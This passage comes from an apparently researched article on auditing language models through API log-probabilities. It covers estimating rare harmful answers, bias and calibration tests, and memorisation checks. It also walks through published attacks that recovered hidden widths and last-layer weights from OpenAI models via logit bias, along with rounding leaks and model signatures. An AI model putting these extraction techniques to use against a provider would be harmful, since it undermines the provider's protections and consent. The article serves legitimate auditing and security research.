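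Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed sentence misses other correct instructions. So they repeated the exercise on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling at least 100 answers to each query and searching them for the key word. The forecasts remained accurate, but 10,000 queries required at least a million answers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to cover many wordings with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration afterwards. If $q$ is the unsafe version, $p$ the original, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 when a separate judge model classes answer $x_i$ as harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers to a prompt $c$ is

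$$\hat P(\text{harmful}\mid c)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i\mid c)}{q(x_i\mid c)}\,h(x_i)$$

A harmful answer that is 2,000 times likelier under the unsafe version therefore counts as 1/2,000 of an answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The researchers tested it on five models with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully at temperature zero, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to give similar estimates. This reduction is much smaller than in the single-token case because the method still has to generate and judge hundreds of complete answers.

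It also showed that even a precise probability for one prompt can be far from the probability for the same request in other words. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, was $5\times10^{-12}$. An ordinary rewording raised it to 0.0015.

Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights to build the unsafe version, but the formula uses the original model only to score supplied text. An outsider could in principle use a different, open-weight model as $q$ and get $p(x_i\mid c)$ from an endpoint's logprobs. The more the two models differed, the noisier the estimate would be.

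Logprobs are less helpful for estimating how many prompts trigger a bad answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies cases where only one prompt in 100,000 to one in a billion makes a given token the model's top choice. Its method uses the model's internal activations, which ordinary endpoints don't return, and the paper tests it on models with only one to four layers.

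### Bias and other influences on an answer

An auditor can test for bias by changing one detail of a prompt and measuring how the probabilities move. The answer may stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used this approach to test whether models follow a pre-filled suggestion. In one of its two games, the model chooses how many tokens, from 0 to 30, to take from a pool shared with three other players. The researchers measured the probability of each number with no suggestion, then measured it again after adding a line that pre-filled one number. If the probability of 18 rises from 0.10 to 0.75 when the prompt suggests 18, the "net pull" of the suggestion is 0.65.

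On average across seven models, including four of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the pull toward the suggested value was positive for all six values tested. It depended heavily on wording, and the same model could follow a suggestion strongly in one phrasing and almost ignore it in another. The study covers only models whose endpoints return logprobs.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* shows what an audit can miss when an endpoint does not score supplied text. The study tested whether models that choose actions, such as whom to email, are influenced by information from sources they should not rely on. On open-weight models, the researchers added up the log-odds of the correct action's tokens, $\ln q-\ln(1-q)$ for a token with probability $q$. A competing claim lowered this score by 2.079 when the prompt labelled its source as trusted and by 1.098 when the label said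 untrusted. The models therefore took the label into account, but the untrusted claim still had more than half the effect of the trusted one. Changing the label altered the model's choice in only 5.4% of these cases, so an audit of choices alone would have recorded no effect of the label in most of them.

For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers had to use the yes-or-no question described earlier. This weaker measure separated high cases from low ones for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4o. Either GPT-4o behaves differently or the question was too crude to measure its behaviour, and this result can't settle which.

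Exact probabilities also do not make up for a poor choice of prompts. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) compared tests that change the prompt with tests that change a model's internal activations, on tasks such as credit scoring. Tests that replaced explicit gender words in the prompt often suggested little bias, while the internal tests indicated substantial bias. Prompts with masculine or feminine names revealed some of the bias that the tests with explicit words had missed.

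### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the auditor groups answers by their probability, finds the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

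In the self-published post *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) reports that this error ranged from 0.066 to 0.564 across 11 models tested on 167 questions. On a harder set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.3-70B had an average confidence of 91% but was right 39% of the time.

An auditor can measure calibration without logprobs if the endpoint accepts a logit bias, as Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show. The method works for yes-or-no questions at temperature zero. To find out whether the hidden probability of "yes" is at least $t$, the auditor adds

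$$b_t=-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

to the logit of "yes". For $t=0.8$, the bias is −1.386. A model with a hidden probability of 0.9 prefers "yes" by 2.197 logits and still answers "yes". With a hidden probability of 0.7, the lead is only 0.847 and the answer becomes "no".

Many such queries on one question would pin down its probability, but Plaud and colleagues use only one query per question. Take the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. If "yes" is correct and the model gives it 0.7, the score is $0.3^2=0.09$. The auditor draws $t$ at random between 0 and 1, records 0 if the model still answers "yes", and records $2(1-t)$ if it switches to "no". On average this gives

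$$\int_{0.7}^{1}2(1-t)\,dt=0.09$$

which is the Brier score, although the auditor never learned the 0.7. (If "no" is correct, the auditor records $2t$ when the model answers "yes" and 0 otherwise.) A single reading is very noisy, but over 1,000 questions the random thresholds add an error with a standard deviation of at most 0.018.

Calibration error is harder to estimate this way. According to the convergence rates in the paper, cutting the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as many questions with full probabilities, and about 316 times as many with one query per question.

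Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding the probabilities to imitate a restricted API. Their method estimated calibration error from one query per question. Recovering each probability by repeated queries needed four or five queries per question to reach the same accuracy. They also used single queries on 1,024 questions to choose a temperature that corrects a model's over- or underconfidence, which achieved more than 98% of the improvement possible with full probabilities. They did not test a commercial endpoint, and their estimates of scores such as the Brier score do not extend directly to questions with more than two possible answers.

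### Memorised text and contaminated tests

A model that has memorised a passage gives it a far higher probability than it gives ordinary text. Even if a model gave each token of an unfamiliar 50-token passage a probability of 0.3, the passage would have a probability of about $7\times10^{-27}$. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001, which for 50 tokens requires a typical token probability of about 0.87. By this standard, they could extract 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested word for word from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and 2.57% when they included near-copies.

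A model can easily predict some text without having memorised it, such as a list of the months. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore describes setting the threshold with text from outside the training data. Finding such text is harder for closed-weight models, because outsiders usually cannot inspect their training data, but text written after the model's release is a safe control.

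The same measurement can show whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, which would inflate its score. The auditor supplies the questions and compares their logprobs with those of similar new questions. This requires an endpoint that scores supplied text. For endpoints that return only answers, *DE-COP* (2024) offers a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick out a book's exact text. Models tend to favour certain letters whatever the options are. *DE-COP* corrected for this on open models by measuring the probabilities of the letters A to D on 30 books the models had not seen.

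Audits of commercial models often have to rely on generated text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had no logprobs for the four models they tested in *Extracting books from production language models*, so they measured how much of each book appeared in the models' output. A low figure is hard to interpret, since a model may have memorised a book and still refuse to recite it.

### What the endpoint leaves out

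All these measurements become less certain when the relevant token is missing from the top-k list. The list still sets an upper limit on its probability. If the last logprob is −9, no unlisted token has a probability above 0.00012. That limit may be low enough to rule out a common harmful answer, but not one that occurs once in a million replies.

Auditors can also measure coverage, the share of the total probability that the list accounts for. Montero-Porras and colleagues added up the probabilities of the valid answers among the top five tokens and excluded any case with a sum below 0.90 from analyses that needed the full distribution. This avoids guessing at missing values, but it tends to exclude the cases where the model is least certain.

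If the endpoint reports logprobs after applying a logit bias, the auditor can push a rare token onto the list and undo the effect. *Data Contamination Calibration for Black-box LLMs* (2024) does this by subtracting the bias from the reported logprob. That is only approximate, because raising one token lowers all the others. With a bias of $\gamma$ and a reported probability of $p'$, the exact correction is

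$$p=\frac{p'}{p'+e^{\gamma}(1-p')}$$

A bias of 10 raises a token from 0.00001 to about 0.18. Simple subtraction would put the original probability about 18% too low.

Sneiderman measured the effect of truncating the lists of token probabilities by running four models on his own hardware. On multiple-choice questions, lists of five tokens gave the same calibration error as nearly complete lists. In open-ended text, however, lists of 20 tokens omitted more than 1% of the probability at about one token position in five.

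Entropy, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, is defined as $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, so leaving out the unlisted tokens always makes it too low. This can distort the result even when those tokens hold only 1% of the probability. The missing entropy is then at least 0.046 nats, and reaches about 0.16 nats if 100,000 tokens share that 1% equally, compared with 0.69 nats for the entropy of a fair coin toss. The auditor cannot tell where between 0.046 and 0.16 the missing amount lies.

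Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is $e$ raised to the average negative logprob of the text's tokens, so at each position the auditor needs only the logprob of the token that actually appears there. If a text has 100 tokens, 98 with a logprob of −1 and two with −12, its perplexity is 3.39. If the provider's list of logprobs stops at −7 and the auditor uses that value for the two missing tokens, the result is 3.06, and leaving them out gives 2.72. Both errors make the text look more familiar to the model than it is, which could lead to a false finding of memorisation.

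Hidden reasoning causes a different problem, because the logprobs of an answer depend on the reasoning that came before it. Suppose that one hidden chain of reasoning in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.9, while the rest lead to a refusal. The overall probability of harm is 0.0009, but the logprobs from a typical reply put it near zero. The auditor has to sample thousands of replies to find the exception, so logprobs do little to reduce the sampling needed. Importance sampling does not avoid this, since Angell and colleagues' formula for reasoning models requires the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched reasoning off in the GPT models, so their results apply to those models only with reasoning off.

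Many audits also look only at the first token of an answer, which may not determine the rest. "I" can begin both "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that". In the game with numbers from 0 to 30, a first token of "2" may be the whole answer or the start of 23, so the researchers counted it as 2 only if the answer ended there. Sneiderman compared five ways of turning token probabilities into one confidence score, including using the first token alone. The choice changed a model's calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, much more than truncation did. An auditor can check first-token probabilities against the frequencies of answers in a sample of a few hundred complete responses, but only for answers common enough to appear in the sample.

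## What published probabilities reveal about a model's internals

Logprobs contain information about how a model was built as well as how it behaves. In March 2024, two research groups each showed that outsiders could use logprobs to work out an architectural detail that OpenAI had kept secret. One group also recovered a complete layer of weights from two OpenAI models. Both results rest on a short linear algebra argument.

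### Why the logits lie in a subspace

Just before a model scores the tokens in its vocabulary, its representation of the text so far is a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of this list, $d$, is the model's hidden width. The last layer is a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. Multiplying $W$ by the hidden vector $h$ gives the logits $\ell$:

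$$\ell = Wh,\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{v\times d},\quad h\in\mathbb{R}^{d}$$

The matrix is tall because vocabularies are much larger than hidden widths. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192, so it computes 128,256 logits from only 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't vary independently of one another.

A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows what this means. Let the rows of $W$ be (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (1, −1) for D. Three prompts might produce these values:

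| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

C's logit is the sum of A's and B's, and D's is A's minus B's. These relations hold for every prompt because they come from $W$, and the prompt affects only the hidden vector. If the four logits are treated as a point in four-dimensional space, every point this model can produce lies on a single plane. The third row of logits is 1.25 times the first minus 0.75 times the second, and the logits for any other prompt would also be a linear combination of the first two rows.

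The rank of a collection of vectors is the size of the largest subset in which no vector is a linear combination of the others. Someone who has never seen $W$ but collects many logit vectors will find that their rank stops growing at 2. For a real model it stops at $d$, which reveals the hidden width.

The collected vectors also reveal the plane itself, which is nearly as informative as $W$. The first two rows of logits, written as columns, equal $W$ multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of hidden vectors that the collector doesn't know. In general, the collector obtains $WG$ for some unknown $d\times d$ matrix $G$. The collector can't determine $G$ from the linear rules, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden vectors $G^{-1}h$ would produce the same logits.

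Endpoints return logprobs instead of logits, but this makes little difference. For the first prompt, the logprobs are −1.494, −2.494, −0.494 and −2.494, which are the logits minus 3.494. C's value is no longer the sum of A's and B's. However, C and D still add up to twice A, because both sides include the unknown constant twice. In general, subtracting each vector's average from its entries removes the constant, and the rank can then be measured as before.

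Rounding errors complicate the measurement because each one looks like a tiny new direction. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of the collected vectors, which measure how far the vectors extend in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values suddenly fall almost to zero. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of this method on six open models, with results within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the result was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

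### What Carlini and colleagues recovered from OpenAI

A list of five or 20 logprobs is too short to show a width in the thousands. In early 2024, however, OpenAI's endpoint also let users add a logit bias, which affected the returned logprobs. With both features, an outsider could reconstruct the logits of the whole vocabulary, apart from the constant. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, got OpenAI's permission to try this on five of its models.

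| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers withheld the two gpt-3.5-turbo widths at the company's request. They published the other three because OpenAI had since deprecated those models.

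The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage. The paper's text says that this worked on all five models, but its table marks the other three as not attempted, to protect the weights. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo also applies only to the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much. For ada and babbage, the recovered weights had a root mean square error of less than 0.0007, after the researchers used the real weights to work out $G$. They then deleted the data.

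The method recovered none of the earlier layers. Those layers are nonlinear, so their outputs don't follow simple rules like the ones in the toy model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to them.

In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the team says it first discovered the method in 2020. It told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Customers noticed the change on OpenAI's API and discussed it on the company's developer forum. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user reported that since March 3 a logit bias had still influenced which token the model produced but no longer changed the logprobs. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another user dated the change to about March 4, 2024.

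The change also affected people who had no interest in OpenAI's weights. The user in the first thread had been using the bias to make the top logprobs cover a chosen set of tokens. Auditors can no longer use the bias to measure a rare token's probability on OpenAI's endpoint.

### The width of gpt-3.5-turbo

The second group was less restricted in what it could publish. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 next-token distributions from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, but the researchers estimated the model's width at 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that faulty readings can only add dimensions, so 504 corrupted outputs would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

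Faulty readings do push the estimate upwards, but the argument from powers of two is weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and some early Llama models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650, and the same researchers used it that way in a later paper. Carlini and colleagues' confirmed figures for gpt-3.5-turbo remain unpublished, so they could not settle the matter publicly.

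Estimating a model's total size from its width is even less certain. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters and suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo might use a similar number for each token. A mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters in total. A provider can also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look like a model with a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to the hidden vector and extra columns to the last layer.

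### The subspace as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in using the subspace to hold providers to account. Two different models almost never have the same subspace, so a subspace can serve as a model's signature. In the toy model, the logprobs of C and D always add up to twice that of A. If further training changed D's row from (1, −1) to (1, −0.9), this rule would fail for every prompt whose second hidden number was not zero. They checked a complete output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70M against the subspaces of other checkpoints and similar models. The output fitted only its own checkpoint's subspace, and not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it.

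An auditor can check the signature without knowing the prompt, because a hidden system prompt changes $h$ but not $W$. This avoids one of the main difficulties in comparing an endpoint with a reference distribution. For an open-weight model, the auditor can take $W$ from the downloaded copy and check whether the endpoint's logprobs fit it.

The test also shows what kind of change a provider has made, whereas Chauvin and colleagues' logprob tracking shows only that something changed. If the logprobs change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. A new subspace suggests that the provider has retrained the whole model. A LoRA update to the last layer should shift the subspace in only a few directions, but Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient way to detect this and left it to future work.

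All of this requires far more logprobs than public endpoints return. A model of width $d$ has $d$ unknown hidden numbers and one unknown constant, so it can usually fit any $d+1$ logprobs exactly. An auditor therefore needs at least $d+2$ logprobs from the same position to test anything. For a width of 4,096, the minimum is 4,098 logprobs, while almost any model could fit a top-20 list.

A matching signature is also evidence only about the last layer, because a provider could retrain every earlier layer without changing the signature. A mismatch doesn't prove that the two models are unrelated, because a provider could hide its use of someone else's open model by fine-tuning it slightly so that the signature no longer matched.

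### Signatures that are hard to forge

Anyone who has found a model's subspace can also construct outputs that lie in it. Adding the first two rows of the toy table gives logits of 4, 0, 4 and 4, which satisfy both rules even though the model didn't produce them. A provider could use the same method to make one model's logprobs look like another's.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses a stricter rule that such forgeries break. In nearly all current models, a normalisation step before the last layer scales every hidden vector to the same length. The possible vectors then lie on a sphere, which the later weights stretch, rotate and shift into an ellipsoid. In the toy table, the squares of the two hidden numbers always add up to 5, so the squares of A's and B's logits do too. For the forged vector, the squares of those logits add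 up to 16.

The researchers tested this on outputs from four open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first forged the simpler signature by adjusting each model's outputs to fit the other models' subspaces. The ellipsoid still identified the true source, because that model's outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to its ellipsoid than the forgeries were.

A forger would have to find the ellipsoid, which takes many more outputs than finding the subspace. For a model of width $d$, the ellipsoid's general equation has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, or about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096, while about 4,096 outputs are enough to find the subspace. The researchers estimated that collecting the outputs for the ellipsoid at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter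 model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

The calculation that follows is even harder. Its running time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes it take 64 times as long. The researchers succeeded with a model of 1 million parameters and a width of 64. Extrapolating from widths of up to 256, they estimated that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn that such figures are only a guide to intuition. They also can't rule out a faster method, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

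They propose that providers share the ellipsoid with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the logprobs without seeing the prompt or the rest of the model. But the check covers each token position separately, so a dishonest user could collect genuine outputs from different prompts and splice them into an answer the model never gave. The researchers suggest two defences: keeping a record of everything the model has produced, and using software to reconstruct the preceding text from the logprobs. Neither is simple to run at scale.

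*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer signature that uses only the order in which a model ranks its tokens, without their probability values. In the toy model, A's logit is always halfway between C's and D's, so A always ranks between them, which leaves only eight of the 24 possible orders. With real vocabularies, a model can produce such a small share of the possible orders that a single complete ranking almost certainly identifies it. In a test of 100 rankings from Pythia-70M, the model could no longer produce any of them in full after one further training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001.

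They prove that constructing a last layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can solve every case in a practical amount of time as the problem grows. The word "unforgeable" in the title is based on this proof, which concerns the hardest cases and not the average one. The proof also covers only forged weights, and whether someone could forge individual rankings without the weights remains an open question.

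Finlayson and colleagues could also approximately reconstruct the last layer of Pythia-70M from enough complete token rankings, although not nearly well enough to copy the model's signature. Shorter lists of about 370 tokens were enough to distinguish the model from a close relative in half of the tests. The reconstruction resembled the true layer more closely than the relative's last layer did only when the lists had more than about 16,000 tokens. A provider could return lists between these lengths to make its model identifiable without revealing much of the layer. For the larger Olmo 3 8B, one test ranking needed 2,481 tokens to rule out a later version of the same model, so a top-20 list would again be much too short.

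Storing the weights at lower precision also changes the ranking signature completely, so a provider that openly serves an 8-bit version would fail a check against the original weights.

### What rounding gives away

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando et al., ICLR 2026) shows how to infer the number format a provider uses for a model's logits from a top-20 list. A 16-bit format such as BF16 can represent only certain values. Computing the logprobs subtracts the same constant from every logit, usually with 32-bit precision, and the results generally aren't values that BF16 can represent. If adding a single constant to all 20 logprobs gives values that BF16 can represent, the logits were almost certainly in BF16. In one of the paper's examples, adding 3.1374 to logprobs of −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288 gives, to within rounding, 2.125, 0.765625 and 0.30859375, which BF16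 can represent exactly.

Zhang and colleagues found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They had no independent confirmation of these results. In tests with known formats, the method misidentified one of the two 8-bit formats as the other 11% of the time.

This method measures only the logits, so it cannot show whether a model's weights are quantised. A provider could store the weights in 4 bits and still compute the logits in BF16, and the result would look the same. Any 32-bit rescaling of the logits would also hide their original format, and a little random noise in the logprobs would defeat the method. The researchers call the leak "a relatively minor one", but a sudden change of format is still useful evidence that a provider has altered its software.

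Rounding can also expose the constant that logprobs normally hide. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) uses the fact that the gaps between the numbers a computer can represent grow with the size of the numbers. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as logits of 29.875 and 27.875, but adding a logit bias can make the two pairs round differently, which may change the token the endpoint returns. On three common programs for running language models, Chen and Gong recovered original logits for all 128 test inputs to a small Qwen model, using only the tokens it returned. In a separate experiment, they extracted the last layer of a model with a width of 64, up to the unknown matrix $G$. The method assumes greedy decoding and logits that stay the same from one query to the next, but nondeterminism on a busy commercial server would often change the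 logits. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias removed the leak.

### How much a provider loses

The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Llama 3 70B, it has about 1.05 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. The share is much larger in very small models, and in Pythia-70M it is more than a third. The layer is also of little use by itself. In the toy model, someone who knows that C's logit is the sum of A's and B's can't tell from that which prompt leads to the hidden vector (2, 1). Someone who stole the layer would still need a network that turns every prompt into the right hidden vector, as all the other layers do. Known methods for exactly extracting a complete network work only on small networks of a much simpler kind.

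OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's architecture from its report on the model. It also asked that the gpt-3.5-turbo widths be kept secret, which suggests that it considered even this one number sensitive for a current product. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. They worried more about later attacks that might build on it, and left open whether such theft is a greater threat than distillation, which needs only ordinary access.

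Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that the benefits of the leak outweigh the harms and that providers should treat it as a feature. In their view, customers gain a way to detect unannounced changes, while a competitor can't improve its own model by knowing the width of someone else's. Their argument about width is convincing, but they also play down the fact that the subspace makes full distributions cheaper to collect, on the grounds that distillation and the recovery of hidden prompts were already known threats. This is less convincing because cost is much of what protects a provider from both, and by their own estimates, knowing the subspace reduces the queries needed for one full distribution from 25,000 to 800. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) later used the same subspace to recover hidden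 prompts from logprobs.

The disagreement matters only for closed-weight models, since anyone can download the last layer of an open one. For closed models, the reconstructions of the last layer relied more on the logit bias than on the short lists of logprobs that auditors use. Carlini and colleagues could recover logits without any logprobs, as long as they could set a bias and see which token came back, though this took 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that withdrawing logprobs would only slow an attacker down, but they knew of no way to recover full distributions from an endpoint without a logit bias.

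A provider could therefore protect its last layer by removing the logit bias setting while still publishing the top 20 logprobs. Customers would lose a way to steer the model's output, and auditors would lose the calibration test that Plaud and colleagues built on it. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. This replacement now looks less safe than it did in 2024, because a user who can forbid tokens can work out how the model ranks them, and complete rankings are enough to approximate the layer.

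## Why providers limit disclosure

Removing the logit bias is enough to protect a model's last layer, yet several providers also withhold or restrict logprobs. Outsiders usually attribute this to fear of distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs or probabilities. The providers have explained why they hide their models' reasoning, but their documentation seldom explains why they withhold logprobs.

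### What the main providers return

Cai and colleagues compared eleven services in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 logprobs, while Google's Vertex AI, Anyscale and Hugging Face returned the top five. Together AI and Cohere gave the logprob of a single token at each position. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon's Bedrock and Nebius returned none. Later that year, Chauvin and colleagues got logprobs from 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter.

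The table gives the most recent position for six developers. The entries for OpenAI and xAI come from their own documentation. Those for Google and Anthropic come from an article, republished by the technology publisher O'Reilly, that criticises how little the companies' APIs reveal.

| Provider | Logprobs at each position | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 20, but not from every reasoning model | 2026 |
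| Google | Up to 20 | 2026 |
| xAI | Up to 8, but none from Grok 4.20 onwards | 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Up to 20 | 2025 |
| Mistral | None | 2025 |

xAI has withdrawn the most. In 2025, all its models on OpenRouter returned logprobs. According to xAI's *Chat Completions*, the reference page for its endpoint, Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support them, and the endpoint silently ignores any request for them. A monitoring program would keep receiving ordinary answers with no error message, so its operator would have to notice that the numbers had stopped.

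Google has moved in the other direction, but unevenly. In the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reported hitting a daily limit after three calls requesting logprobs from Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the official introduction of logprobs on Vertex AI that July. In another thread, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user who had relied on them for almost a year called access "very, very inconsistent". A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google left the logprobs setting out of its newer interface.

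Berry (2026) presents *LLMbench*, a tool for reading models' answers alongside their token probabilities, and writes that commercial APIs increasingly return these probabilities. His list of compatible models is short, however: Gemini 2.0 and later, OpenAI's models, and selected open models from two hosting companies. His worked example compares Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o, both old models by then.

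### Reasoning models

The restrictions are tightest for models that reason before they answer. In 2025, Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, listed logprobs, logit bias, temperature and top_p among the settings that reasoning models did not support.

Providers can still return logprobs for reasoning models, because these models also compute a distribution before every token. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues collected logprobs from two reasoning models, xAI's Grok 4 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, the latter hosted by Crusoe.

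OpenAI's support for logprobs has varied from model to model. According to the O'Reilly article, the company no longer provides them for its GPT-5 models. But in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report getting logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning switched off. Requests to the original GPT-5 models failed with an error message that reasoning models don't support logprobs.

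Even when the endpoint returns logprobs, they cover only part of what the model wrote. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for the reasoning tokens but can see only a summary of the reasoning. In the guide's example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. An auditor with the logprobs of every visible token would have data on 14% of that output.

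### How OpenAI's access rules changed

OpenAI's early API for GPT-3 returned logprobs, but the chat endpoint it opened to developers in March 2023 did not. OpenAI had restored them by December 20 of that year, when its *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to request up to five alternatives at each position. The maximum later rose to 20.

The next restriction came in March 2024, when OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported logprobs. Its API reference still lists the setting. According to Cai and colleagues, several other large providers also removed or restricted logit bias after the extraction papers. xAI's reference page marks it as unsupported.

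More recent changes are harder to date, because users discovered them through failed requests. In the GPT-5.2 thread, one user tested four models and found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned one, but requests for two or more produced a general server error. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while requests to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. One participant complained that a company should either make the feature work or say that the feature is prohibited. OpenAI did not explain the failures in the thread, so they may have been a bug.

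Because of this uncertainty, an auditor may not be able to tell whether a gap in the data means that the provider has changed its policy, broken its software or substituted a model that doesn't support logprobs.

### What a copier learns from a distribution

The developer of a copied model, known as the student, adjusts it until its next-token distribution resembles that of the original, known as the teacher. Let $p_i$ be the teacher's probability for token $i$ and $q_i$ the student's. A developer who can see the whole distribution trains the student to minimise the cross-entropy:

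$$L_{\text{full}}=-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i$$

A developer who sees only the sampled token $y$ has to use a simpler loss:

$$L_{\text{sampled}}=-\ln q_y$$

Over many samples, the average of $L_{\text{sampled}}$ equals $L_{\text{full}}$, so both losses push the student towards the same distribution, but the sampled loss is much noisier. At each training step, the student's logit for token $i$ moves in proportion to a target minus $q_i$. The target is $p_i$ when training on the full distribution, but when training on a sampled token it is 1 for that token and 0 for all others.

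Suppose the teacher gives four tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.03, and an untrained student gives each of them 0.25.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Correction from the full distribution | Correction if A is sampled | Correction if B is sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.25 | −0.18 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
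| D | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

One time in five, the sample is B, and the student learns to make A less likely when A should become more likely. We can compare the noise with the correction by summing the squares of the numbers in each. The sum is 0.29 for the correction from the full distribution, and it averages $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, or 0.46, for the noise in a single sample.

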